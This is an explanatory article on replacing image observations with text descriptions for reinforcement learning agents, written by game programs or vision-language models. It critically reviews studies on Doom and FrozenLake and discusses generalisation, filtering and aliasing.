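# Text descriptions of images as state representations for reinforcement learning agents

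## Learning from images and learning from descriptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Many agents play video games or steer robots, and they usually learn directly from screen or camera pixels. A smaller line of work replaces the image with a written description, so the agent learns from sentences such as "a monster stands to your left". In more recent versions, a pretrained model that can describe images in text generates these sentences.

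In dialogue systems and text adventure games, the agent's situation already consists of words. Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace the dialogue work back more than two decades. They found no consensus on how to build text inputs, and asked researchers to justify their choices and report the ones that hurt learning. Researchers who replace images with descriptions also have to justify using text at all, because the agent could have been given the image.

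### The learning loop

Interaction runs in steps. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ (an image, in most of what follows) and chooses an action aₜ. The environment returns a reward rₜ and moves to its next state. The state is everything about the environment that bears on what happens next, such as the position and health of every monster in a game. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps the agent's input to a choice of action. In practice it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

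Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

An image rarely shows the whole state, a problem called partial observability. A still frame of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving, and a first-person view hides whatever is behind the player. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives two common remedies, which are to feed the agent its last few observations together or to use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. A text description of a single frame lacks the same information as the frame.

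Several of the agents below learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and improving the policy on that batch, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less so. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and A (the advantage) measures how much better the action was than the policy's average, PPO maximises

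min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ).

The clip removes any gain from moving ρ more than ε away from 1 in the favoured direction. With ε = 0.2, if a good action had probability 0.50, raising that probability above 0.60 brings no further gain. *Language is Power* (Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2019) describes this as forcing conservative updates.

Some of the cases instead use behavioural cloning, which involves no rewards. Recordings of an expert pair each observation with the action the expert took, and the policy learns to predict the action from the observation, much as a spam filter learns from labelled emails. The agent never has to explore, but it learns only from situations that the expert visited. Researchers can also describe the fixed set of recorded images once, in advance, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error keeps producing new images to describe.

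### Why a perfect training score can mean little

A nuisance is a feature that changes the observation but not the best action. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the style of the buildings and the car's own colour as examples for a self-driving car. It treats each image as a rendering of both the state and a context made up of nuisances.

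Suppose the context never varies during training and the background is always black. One policy could find the player by its shape, and another by its contrast with black. Both can earn a perfect training score, so the reward doesn't push the network towards the shape-based policy, which would still work on a purple background.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visual changes can hurt an agent trained on images. The researchers built a simple side-scrolling platform game in which they could change one visual feature at a time while keeping the physics and rewards the same. They trained a standard PPO agent on single frames and counted a run as a success if the agent travelled nearly the whole length of the course.

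| Training visuals | Test visuals | Success in training | Success in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| normal colour | colour saturation set to zero | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| black background | purple background | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| cyan layout | red layout | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| red, green and blue backgrounds | purple, lime and indigo backgrounds | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| one background image | a different image | 0.94 | 0.85 |
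| three background images | a different image | 0.77 | 0.78 |

These scores average the best result from each of ten training runs, so if anything they overstate the agent's performance. Judging by the error bars, the training scores of 0.80 and 0.90 mostly reflect a run or two that never learned the game. In the greyscale test, the agent covered an average of 436 of the 490 units needed for success, so it kept running but failed to finish. It succeeded less often than a policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump, which succeeds 59% of the time, though with a far worse return because jumping loses points. In the bottom rows, where the background varied during training, a new background reduced performance much less. Cherepanov and colleagues chose these pairs after a pilot sweep on one small game and do not offer them as a general ranking of visual changes.

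They also give an exact account of what goes wrong. Write Oᵥ(o | s) for the probability that state s produces image o under visual setting v. The policy chooses from images, but one can average over the images to get its behaviour in each state:

πᵥ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) · Oᵥ(o | s)

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for an agent that acts on the current image alone, running π under setting v yields the same distribution of states and actions as running πᵥ with direct access to the state. Changing the background is therefore equivalent to changing the policy, so the agent does different things in the same situations even though its weights are the same.

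Correlations between objects can also mislead an agent. In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled enemy moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that trained agents rely on the enemy's paddle, and that performance drops when the enemy is hidden or behaves differently. Maps of which pixels matter to the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which is falsely reassuring. The same study tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. Changes of colour barely affected them, but most changes to the gameplay still did, even ones that made the game easier for people. Text descriptions may have the same problem, since they also name objects and can include the position of the enemy's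 paddle even if they omit its colour.

Researchers look for such failures with an out-of-distribution test, in which they evaluate the agent in conditions that differ from those of training, with no further learning. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) follows the usual pattern, training in one fixed environment and testing with unfamiliar backgrounds and colours. Studies of text input normally compare their agent with a pixel baseline, meaning an agent trained directly on images.

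### The usual remedy within pixels

Data augmentation alters the training images so that the nuisances vary. Common alterations include cropping or shifting the image, changing its brightness and colours, adding noise, and overlaying an unrelated picture. The simplest method trains on the altered images as if they were real. A stricter method adds a penalty whenever the agent's policy or estimate of future reward differs between an image and its altered copy.

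All of this assumes that the alteration leaves the best action unchanged, and somebody has to judge when that holds. Rahman and Xue (2024), in *Natural Language-based State Representation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that designers often apply random changes without regard to what the task needs. In KAGE-Bench, for example, pasting randomly coloured patches onto the screen improved the PPO agent on seven of the eight hardest tests, though large gaps remained. Random cropping and resizing stopped it from learning, with training success around 0.01. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that cropping disrupted the screen positions the agent needed to time its jumps.

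Pixel methods have kept improving, however. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) builds on TD-MPC2, an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of its environment. Such agents are especially vulnerable to visual disturbances because an error in reading the first image grows as the agent predicts further into the future. *VIGOR* trains the model to predict the same future from an altered image as from a nearly unaltered one. Training used only clean scenes, and the tests covered seven kinds of visual disturbance. Average test return rose from 599 to 778 on a set of simulated movement tasks and from 40 to 132 on a set of robot-arm tasks. Beating a plain pixel baseline therefore does not show that a text agent outperforms the best pixel methods.

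### From image to words to action

The text route replaces the pixels with a chain of steps:

o → d = V(o) → d′ = F(d) → z = E(d′) → a ~ π(· | z)

V turns the image o into a description d. The filter F removes details judged irrelevant to the task, leaving d′. E then converts d′ into a text embedding z, a fixed-length vector, and the policy samples an action a from a probability distribution that depends on z. Rahman and Xue used all of these steps. Other systems omit the filter, use an ordinary program to write the description, or have a language model choose the action directly from the text.

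The filter is usually a language model, which is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes whole passages by predicting repeatedly, and further training makes it follow a written instruction, called a prompt. A filtering prompt can simply ask the model to rewrite the description without colour information. Writing this prompt requires knowledge of the task, because someone has to decide that colour does not matter.

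V is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. In a common design, a network called an image encoder converts the image into vectors, and a language model generates text from those vectors and the prompt. The prompt might be just a request for a description of the scene, or a question about particular objects.

E has to turn descriptions of varying length into the fixed number of values that a policy network takes as input. The oldest method gives every word in the dictionary its own position in a long vector and counts occurrences. Later methods use much shorter vectors and rest on the idea that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so "monster" and "demon" end up close together. Sentence embedding models do the same for whole passages. This closeness can help the agent treat two wordings of the same situation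 alike. It can also make different situations hard to tell apart, because "the hole is to your left" and "the hole is to your right" are nearly the same sentence but call for opposite moves.

V, F and E are normally frozen, so training changes only the weights of the policy and of any network that estimates future reward. Training on rewards therefore cannot make the VLM mention something it left out, but a person can read the descriptions, notice the omission and rewrite the prompt. People can read d and d′, but not the policy's weights or z, which is a list of numbers.

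The formula for πᵥ implies that if every state leads to the same z under a black background and a purple one, the policy gives the same action probabilities under both, and the loss from the change is exactly zero. No amount of augmentation guarantees this for a pixel agent. But the condition is strict, because a VLM may word its description differently when the background changes, or even when it is given the same image twice, which changes z. The opposite error is aliasing, giving the same description to two situations that call for different actions. An agent that acts on z alone must behave identically in both, however long it trains.

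### Three claims and a cost

Echchahed and Castro list this approach among the promising directions at the end of their survey and claim three benefits for it. It can improve generalisation, because disturbances in the image affect descriptions less than pixels. The pretrained models can identify objects and filter out irrelevant detail, using knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to learn by trial and error. Because the descriptions are in ordinary language, they can also make the agent's decisions easier to understand.

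The survey reports one supporting experiment, in which Rahman and Xue used a vision-language model (VLM) to describe FrozenLake, and cites two related works. One of these, *Vision-Language Models Provide Promptable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Mees and colleagues, 2024), prompts a VLM with context about the task and gives the policy the model's embeddings of the image, so the policy does not depend on a finished description alone.

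Echchahed and Castro name only one remaining challenge specifically, the extra computing that large models need. Each KAGE-Bench run took 25 million steps and finished in roughly an hour and a half. If a VLM described the frames one at a time, at one second each, the descriptions alone would take about 290 days.

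## Doom, described by a program

A program with access to a game's internal data can describe each frame almost instantly, and it never mistakes one object for another. In *Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2019) used such a program to compare text with images as input for agents that play Doom, a 1993 first-person shooter. The study is also known as *Language is Power*, and the researchers presented it at a 2020 machine learning workshop as *Semantic State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*.

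Their agents played in ViZDoom, a version of Doom built for research. Besides the screen image, ViZDoom supplies a segmentation map, in which each pixel's value gives the type of object at that point instead of its colour. It also supplies a label for each visible object, which, according to the *GameState* documentation, includes the object's name, its bounding box on the screen, and its position and velocity in the three-dimensional game world. A zombie's label reads "Zombie" whatever the lighting or the wall behind it, so a change of background colour, which ruined the performance of some pixel agents in KAGE-Bench, cannot alter a description written from these labels. The remaining nuisances are irrelevant objects.

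### Patches, counts and sentences

The program divided the screen into vertical strips, called patches, and wrote down how many objects of each type were in each one. The first version had three patches (left, front and right), and later versions added "outer left" and "outer right", then numbered patches on each side. The program also used two distance thresholds to label each object as close to the player, mid or far. A description in this style might read "two monsters close on your left, one medical kit far in front". The researchers wanted to include only what a human player could work out from the screen, so they left out exact distances and anything outside the field of view.

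They kept the front patch narrow so that it could serve as a gun sight, which helps the agent a lot. If the agent can only turn and shoot, "a monster in front" is nearly an instruction to shoot, and "a monster on your left" is nearly an instruction to turn left. An agent that sees pixels has to learn from rewards which part of the screen lines up with the gun.

### From sentences to actions

Each word became a vector of 50 numbers from GloVe, a published set of word embeddings. The vectors, stacked in order, formed a grid with room for 200 words. The program padded shorter descriptions with zeros and cut off longer ones.

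A convolutional network then slid small filters along the grid. Each filter covered 3, 4, 5, 8 or 11 consecutive words and responded to a particular pattern in them. The network kept only each filter's strongest response in the text, so a filter tuned to "monster close in front" would detect that phrase wherever it occurred. Two further layers combined these responses, and an output layer produced one number per action. This network learned from the rewards, unlike the frozen text embedding E in the general scheme.

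The researchers trained agents with PPO and with a second algorithm, deep Q-learning (DQN). DQN estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training reduces the squared gap between that estimate and a slightly better informed one, made after seeing the reward r and the next state s′:

( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

The trained agent picks the action with the highest Q.

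### Six scenarios and added clutter

Five of the six scenarios correspond to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, some of them edited. Schwartz and colleagues designed the last one themselves.

| Scenario | Task | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | aim at a single monster and shoot it | +100 for the kill, −1 per step |
| Health Gathering | collect medical kits while a toxic floor drains health | +1 per step alive |
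| Take Cover | dodge fireballs from a growing number of monsters | +1 per step alive |
| Defend the Center | turn on the spot and shoot monsters that charge from all sides | +1 per kill |
| Defend the Line | step sideways and shoot monsters near the opposite wall | +1 per kill |
| Super | all of the above, moving freely in a room full of objects | +1 per kill |

In each scenario they compared text with the raw image, the segmentation map, and a list of 90 numbers taken from the game data. They trained every agent five times from different random starting points and used the same training settings throughout. They say they roughly matched the number of weights across the networks, but the layers they list come to about 14,000 weights for text and more than four million for a full-size image. To match these counts, they must have either shrunk the image drastically, which would have blurred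 distant monsters, or used a step they do not mention.

To test the effect of nuisances, they filled some levels with objects the agent could not use, such as trees and pillars. An image stays the same size however much it shows, but a description grows with every object. The average word counts show how fast:

| Scenario | 3 patches | 5 patches | 11 patches | 21 patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
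| Basic | 23 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| Basic, heavy clutter | 176 | 271 | 440 | 600 |
| Defend the Center | 28 | 28 | 29 | 33 |
| Defend the Center, heavy clutter | 112 | 178 | 272 | 374 |
| Super | 129 | 181 | 270 | 416 |

Many of these descriptions are longer than the 200 words the grid could hold. The researchers treated the maximum length as a setting to tune, but at 200 words, an agent in the most cluttered Basic level would have received about a third of a typical 21-patch description.

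### Text came out ahead

Schwartz and colleagues report that DQN agents earned more reward with text than with the other inputs, in both plain and cluttered scenarios. Neither pixels nor the list of numbers consistently outperformed the other. The PPO agents showed similar trends. However, the researchers published learning curves without a table of final scores, and each curve is based on five runs, so small gaps are hard to interpret.

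Every kind of agent did worse in the cluttered levels, but agents that read text still scored higher than those given pixels or the list of numbers. The researchers call text highly robust to the added objects. The descriptions were unfiltered and included every tree, so the network had to learn from rewards which words to ignore.

The researchers also checked whether text did better only because the program had divided the screen so finely. They varied the number of patches from 3 to 31, but this made little difference, and text did better throughout. That rules out fine division as the explanation, but even the three-patch version had the gun sight and the distance words.

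They also conclude that text allows better transfer to new situations. But they describe no experiment in which an agent trained in one scenario and then played another, so the study offers little evidence on out-of-distribution performance.

### The same facts in an easier form

The comparison with the segmentation map is the most informative, because the map and the text both come from the game's own labels. Perception was perfect in both cases, so text must have done better because its form made learning easier. However, the two inputs differ slightly in content. The text rounds off the map's exact outlines and positions to a patch, but it also states distances that the program calculated from game coordinates. The map shows distance only through how large things look.

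Distance information can matter a great deal in Doom. Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026), in *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, gave language models each frame as a grid of 40 by 25 characters, with denser characters for brighter areas. In early trials of Defend the Center, GPT-4o-mini survived an average of 54 steps on this input. In the main experiment, which added a matching grid of distances supplied by the game, it survived 104 steps.

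Rewriting the same facts can make them easier for a learner to use. Processing a message cannot add information to it, a standard result in information theory known as the data processing inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a different measure, based on what a learner with limited computing power can extract. By this measure, decrypting a message creates usable information for a reader who could not break the code. The Doom program similarly finds the objects, counts them and sorts them by direction and distance, which a small network would otherwise have to learn to do from rewards.

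The program's counts and distance categories could be given to an agent as plain numbers instead of English, but Schwartz and colleagues did not test such an agent. Their list of 90 numbers comes closest, but they acknowledge that building it lost some of the data. They also point out that such lists depend on an arbitrary order. If two monsters swap places in the list, the network receives a different input for the same situation. The text network is less sensitive to order because it detects a phrase wherever it appears in the description.

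*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) tested the role of English more directly, using behavioural cloning in a simulated home. The researchers started from a pretrained language model and trained it further on expert demonstrations. One version received its goal, history and observations in English. Another received an integer code for each word, and a third received English with the whole vocabulary shuffled, so that a request to put a fork on the table became a string of unrelated words. The figures are success rates, in per cent, on combinations of goals that were absent from training:

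| Input | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | 20,000 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.2 | 26.8 | 58.2 |
| Integer codes | 18.0 | 18.8 | 57.8 |
| Shuffled words | 18.6 | 27.0 | 58.8 |

English helped a little when data were scarce, but not at all by the end. Removing the sequence had a much larger effect. Success fell to 2 per cent when the researchers averaged the words of each part of the input into a single vector. These agents copied experts and used a much larger network than the Doom agents, so the result may not carry over exactly. Still, it suggests that how the Doom program organised its facts could matter more than its use of English.

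Writing an image in characters also does not make it easy for a language model to use. In the main experiment by Golchinfar and colleagues, four general-purpose language models, none of them a leading model today, killed a total of 13 monsters in 28 episodes. A small network trained on about two hours of one researcher's play killed 178 in ten episodes with the same information. Part of the gap came from speed, since the small network took 31 milliseconds per decision and the language models took between 0.6 and 13 seconds. With a fifth as many decisions to make, the small network killed only 10 monsters in ten episodes and the best language model killed 5. But the language models also had to interpret a thousand punctuation marks and a thousand digits, rather than a description such as "a monster close on your left".

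### How strong was the segmentation baseline?

Outperforming a segmentation map means less if the map was a weak input. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, trained PPO agents for ViZDoom matches against eight computer-controlled opponents. On the training map, agents given perfect segmentation maps averaged 15.2 kills per match, the same as agents given pixels, while agents given both averaged 19.3. Segmentation therefore improved performance only when added to the pixels, a combination that Schwartz and colleagues did not test.

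Small choices in how the map is prepared for the network can also make it less useful. Huang followed up a study that found only a marginal benefit from segmentation maps predicted by a neural network. That study had coloured the object types with an arbitrary palette and then shrunk the picture. Shrinking usually blends neighbouring pixels, so the border between two objects can take on a colour that stands for neither. Huang lists this among the likely reasons the benefit was so small.

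### When perception can fail

Huang also tested agents trained on perfect segmentation maps with maps that a neural network predicted from pixels. On the game map used for training, their average fell only slightly, from 15.2 kills to 15.0. On an unfamiliar open game map, it fell by 9 per cent, to 13.9, level with the best of the game's built-in bots. On an unfamiliar game map that was hard to navigate, it fell from 9.1 to 7.8. There the network was bad at recognising shotguns and dead players, so agents went without good weapons and wasted ammunition on corpses.

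Schwartz and colleagues did not face this problem, and their study does not show whether a model, such as the vision-language model in the FrozenLake experiment, can write equally useful descriptions from pixels. They expected errors in automatic image descriptions to be a serious challenge and suspected agents would need extra information, such as what happened in earlier frames, to compensate.

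They also warn that, even when perception is perfect, whoever designs the descriptions may leave out something without realising that the task requires it. They compare choosing what to describe to designing a reward, where an oversight can also teach the agent the wrong thing. Their own descriptions covered where objects were but not how they were moving, although they note that text could include both. In Take Cover, the program gives identical descriptions of two fireballs on the left that are equally far away, even if one is heading for the player and the other is about to miss. An agent that has only the current description cannot know which one to dodge.

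## FrozenLake, described by a vision-language model

The program that described Doom read the game's own data, so it could not misidentify objects. Rahman and Xue instead used a vision-language model (VLM) to describe FrozenLake from images alone. They presented the experiment at a machine learning workshop in 2023 and published it in conference proceedings in 2024. Echchahed and Castro cite it for the claim that agents generalise better from descriptions than from pixels.

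### The game

FrozenLake is a small puzzle in Gymnasium, a free collection of environments for testing reinforcement learning agents. A figure has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The documentation, Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, gives this default map:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 0 | start | ice | ice | ice |
| Row 1 | ice | hole | ice | hole |
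| Row 2 | ice | ice | ice | hole |
| Row 3 | hole | ice | ice | goal |

The agent starts at (0,0) and the goal is at (3,3), where squares are written as (row, column). The agent can move left, down, right or up, and a move off the edge leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. A game ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into a hole, or has made 100 moves, so its average return is the share of games it wins.

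Gymnasium normally gives the agent its position as a number from 0 to 15. Rahman and Xue replaced the number with a colour picture of the whole grid. This picture shows everything the agent needs, unlike a first-person view in Doom.

By default the ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. Rahman and Xue do not say whether they kept this setting, but their agents consistently scored 1.0 in training, so they must have turned slipping off or used an easier map. On the default map with slippery ice, even the best possible policy wins only 14 games in 17, or about 82 per cent, with no limit on the number of moves. Square (1,2) has a hole on either side, so every move from it risks a fall, and an agent can slide into it from the square below. libertininick's *Q-Learning Agent playing FrozenLake-v1* averages 0.75.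 Without slipping, the agent can win every game on the default map with the same six moves: right, right, down, down, down, right.

### From the picture to a move

The picture goes first to LLaVA, an open VLM, with a prompt such as "describe the observation". LLaVA might reply that a small figure stands on light blue ice in the top left corner, with four holes in the ice and a present in the bottom right corner. (This reply is an invented example.)

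LLaMA, a language model from Meta, then edits the text. Rahman and Xue give the example prompt "rewrite the description excluding color information". Given this prompt, LLaMA would change "light blue ice" to "ice" and leave the rest alone. They also suggest using this step to summarise or paraphrase the description.

The sentence embedding model Sentence Transformer then turns the edited text into a vector, which the policy uses to choose a move. Rahman and Xue trained the policy with PPO, starting from the public CleanRL implementation. For comparison, they used the same settings to train a pixel baseline that processed the image with three convolutional layers. They say the two agents differed only in their input layers.

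If someone repaints the lake dark blue, LLaVA might write "dark blue ice", which LLaMA would also shorten to "ice", so the policy would receive the same embedding as before. But if LLaVA mistook the darker ice for open water, it would write "water", and a prompt about colour would not lead LLaMA to correct this.

### The test on unfamiliar ice

Rahman and Xue trained both agents on the default sky-blue ice, then tested them without further training on ice that looked different. They list a darker blue and a textured surface among the variations, but discuss the test results as a whole instead of comparing the surfaces.

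Both agents quickly reached a return of 1.0 in training. On the unfamiliar ice, the text agent kept performing well, while the pixel agent achieved nothing significant. Rahman and Xue plot the test returns but do not give the numbers.

The collapse looks dramatic partly because FrozenLake gives no credit for partial success. The shortest route takes six moves, and one bad choice can ruin it. An agent that reaches the last square before the goal and then keeps pushing down against the edge scores 0, the same as one that falls into a hole on its second move. FrozenLake has no measure of partial progress like the distance covered in KAGE-Bench, so the result shows that the new ice disrupted the pixel agent's behaviour, but not by how much.

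The scoring also limits what one can learn from the three training runs behind each result. Without slipping, the game always starts in the same way and responds to each move in the same way, so an agent that has settled on one move per square will win every test game or lose every one. More test games with such an agent would add no information, so each side of the comparison rests on little more than three yes-or-no outcomes.

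### What the comparison leaves open

The paper describes the text agent's input in conflicting ways. In one passage, the embeddings are additional inputs "complementing the RGB images", but in another, the environment provides a description of the state instead of an image.

If the agent also received the picture, the new colour would still have reached the policy, and the filter could not have guaranteed stable behaviour. If the environment wrote the description, the experiment would resemble the Doom study and would not test a VLM. The rest of the paper suggests that the agent received only text from LLaVA. The method diagram shows this arrangement, and the two agents' input layers accept "images or text embeddings". Rahman and Xue promised to release their code, which would show what the agent received.

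Even on that reading, the text agent had an advantage. The example prompt removes colour, and the test changed the colour of the ice. Rahman and Xue had decided in advance that colour did not matter and built this into the text agent, but gave the pixel agent no equivalent help. They could have used the same knowledge to train a pixel agent on randomly recoloured ice. Without that baseline, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of using text from the benefit of knowing what will change.

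Rahman and Xue had worked on such methods themselves. Their earlier paper, *Bootstrap State Representation using Style Transfer for Better Generalization* (2022), groups training images into clusters and trains a network to redraw an image from one cluster in the style of another. The policy then learns from both the original and the redrawn images. In *Generalization in Deep RL*, Rahman illustrates the idea by asking what would happen if the background were red instead of blue, and reports that the method outperformed several kinds of data augmentation on a standard benchmark. The method might not have helped much in FrozenLake, because it learns its styles from the training images and the training ice had only one colour. Simple random recolouring is not limited to the colours in the training images.

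Rahman and Xue also report no third agent trained on unfiltered descriptions, which would have shown whether the filter mattered. LLaVA may never have mentioned the colour of the ice, leaving LLaMA nothing to remove, or the mention may have changed the embedding too little to hurt the policy's performance. They report no running times either, so the computing time added by the two extra models is unknown.

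### How well did LLaVA see the lake?

Rahman and Xue do not measure the accuracy of the descriptions. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VSP*, tested a newer version of LLaVA on FrozenLake pictures, with maps from 3 by 3 to 8 by 8 squares and randomly placed players, goals and holes. They also trained LLaVA on 10,000 examples of each kind of question and tested it again. The scores are the share of correct answers:

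| Question | Guessing | LLaVA | LLaVA after training | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this square safe? | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Where is the player relative to the goal? | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Which text matches the map? | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Without extra training, LLaVA did no better than guessing. But the test probably understates its ability, because the prompts contained several pictures and long instructions. Each picture takes up 576 tokens, the units in which the model processes its input, and LLaVA was trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. Four pictures alone exceed that. Rahman and Xue's prompt needed only one picture and a short request. The models also date from the first half of 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current VLMs.

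The text agent could still have won with inaccurate descriptions, because PPO can learn which move goes with which text even if the text is false. On the default map, the agent has to choose a move on only 11 squares. Suppose LLaVA always described a figure at (0,1) as being in the bottom right corner. The agent would learn to move right when it received that text, and this would work as long as LLaVA did not use the same text for a square that needs a different move.

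An agent can win every game on this map by knowing only whether the figure is in column 2 above the bottom row. If it is, the agent moves down. Otherwise it moves right. This produces the six winning moves. A training return of 1.0 therefore shows that the descriptions distinguished a few squares, but it doesn't show that they were accurate or complete.

The descriptions don't need to mention the holes either, because the agent learns where they are by falling into them. If every game used a new map, that knowledge would be useless, and the description would have to identify the dangerous squares. LLaVA's performance on that task stayed close to guessing even after training. New maps would have been a much better test of the descriptions than new ice.

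### When it is safe to remove a detail

A filter has to remove irrelevant details, such as the colour of the ice, so that the same situation always produces the same text. It also has to keep any detail that changes the best action, so that for each text, one action is best in every situation that produces it. A policy that receives only the text can then, in principle, do as well as one that receives the full state. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, warn that simplified states generally discard information and may leave an agent unable to represent a good policy.

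Removing colour words is harmless if the description uses the words "hole" and "ice". But if the VLM does not recognise the holes and describes the grid as a mixture of dark blue and pale squares, removing the colour words makes the dangerous squares indistinguishable from the safe ones. Whether the filter is safe therefore depends on the VLM's wording as well as on the task.

Vague descriptions can cause the same problem without any filter. Take the default map without slipping, and suppose that squares (1,0) and (2,0) both produce the text "on the left edge", while every other square has its own description. The two squares need opposite moves:

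| Square | Moving down leads to | Moving right leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1,0) | (2,0), safe ice | (1,1), a hole |
| (2,0) | (3,0), a hole | (2,1), safe ice |

This is aliasing. A memoryless policy, meaning one that acts only on the current text, must choose between the moves with the same probabilities on both squares. Let p be the probability of moving down and 1 − p the probability of moving right. To get through, the agent must move down on the first square and right on the second, which happens with probability

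p(1 − p).

If the agent always moves down (p = 1), it falls into the hole at (3,0). If it always moves right (p = 0), it falls into the hole at (1,1). The best choice is p = 1/2, which gets it through one time in four. Moving left or up doesn't help, because left only bumps it into the edge and up makes it face the same risk again.

Here a policy that chooses at random beats every policy that always responds to a text in the same way. Researchers have known about this effect for decades. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that needs infinitely many steps on average to find a printer if its response to each observation is fixed. For this kind of problem, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proposed including random policies in the search for a good policy, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. *Geometry and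 Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) adds that the amount of aliasing limits how much randomness a memoryless policy can need, whatever the rewards are.

Memory is a better remedy, and *Perseus* (2011) notes that agents need some form of it when different places look alike. In this example, remembering the previous description is enough. An agent that moves down from the start receives "on the left edge" at both (1,0) and (2,0), but the description before it is the start square's at (1,0) and "on the left edge" at (2,0). The agent can therefore learn to move down from (1,0) and right from (2,0).

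A better prompt, such as one that asks the VLM for the row and column, could also fix the problem. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) includes a similar format, which lists the coordinates of the player, the goal and the holes. This gives each square a different description, although a VLM would still have to get the coordinates right.

On the default map, the problem might never show up with a trained agent, because the agent can win every game by moving right along the top row and avoiding the left edge. Gymnasium lets users supply their own maps, and adding a hole at (0,1) would make the left edge the only way through. The same descriptions would then limit the agent to one win in four. If the start square also had the text "on the left edge", the agent would have to move down twice and then right, and its chance of winning would be p²(1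 − p), which is at most 4/27, or about 15 per cent.

VLMs do write such vague descriptions. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) includes a sample response in which a VLM agent playing FrozenLake describes its observation as "The player is on the right side of the grid." How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong move does. Suppose an agent on the default map knows only whether it is in the left or right half. It can always move right in the left half, and in the right half move down 96 per cent of the time and right the other 4 per cent. To reach the bottom, it needs to move down three times in a row, which it manages 88 per cent of the time. Once there, moving down again only bumps into the edge, so the agent can keep trying until it moves right. It wins about 87 per cent of its games, so it could easily pass for a good agent that makes occasional mistakes.

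### Letting the task decide what to keep

Rahman and Xue expect the user or the environment to supply the instruction to ignore colour. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) instead asked a language model to work out from a description of the task what was relevant. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that moves objects on a table. The objects came in 29 types, such as bowls, hearts and letters, and 81 colours and textures.

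The researchers gave GPT-4 a command, such as "Bring me the red heart", and asked separately for each type and colour whether the target object could have that property. GPT-4 reasoned step by step before answering yes or no. Each command required 110 answers. An image editor then produced a mask, a black-and-white picture showing only the relevant objects. The policy learned from the masks by behavioural cloning.

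This method can treat colour differently in different tasks. For "Bring me the heart", every colour is acceptable, so the description omits colour. For "Bring me the red heart", only red hearts should remain. For "Bring me the tiger-colored object", the texture matters and the type of object does not. A fixed instruction to exclude colour would work for the first command but not for the other two, because a red heart and a blue heart would have the same description.

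Some of GPT-4's mistakes appear in the answers that Peng and colleagues showed to participants in a user study. When asked for a vowel with multiple colours, it accepted plain yellow. When asked for a consonant with a warm colour, it accepted stripes of dark red and blue but rejected stripes of dark red and purple. Wrongly accepting an object leaves something irrelevant in view, which can distract the policy, while wrongly rejecting one can remove the object the robot is supposed to pick up. The researchers made a mistake too, as their list of correct answers for the consonant task omits the letter T, which GPT-4 included.

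The mistakes had little effect on performance overall. The method performed about as well when participants could correct GPT-4's choices as when they could not. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, both versions outperformed ordinary behavioural cloning from images. Checking GPT-4's choices also took people much less time than choosing the features themselves. When Peng and colleagues changed the objects' colours or added a distracting object, policies trained on masks performed better than a baseline trained on images with added noise in the demonstrations.

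Peng and colleagues trained a version that received an embedding of the relevant features in words instead of the mask. After the same changes, it did worse than the versions with masks. In these tasks, the features were types and colours. A phrase such as "red heart" identifies the object the arm should reach for but not its location, while the mask shows both. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some features, such as relative position, are hard to express in words.

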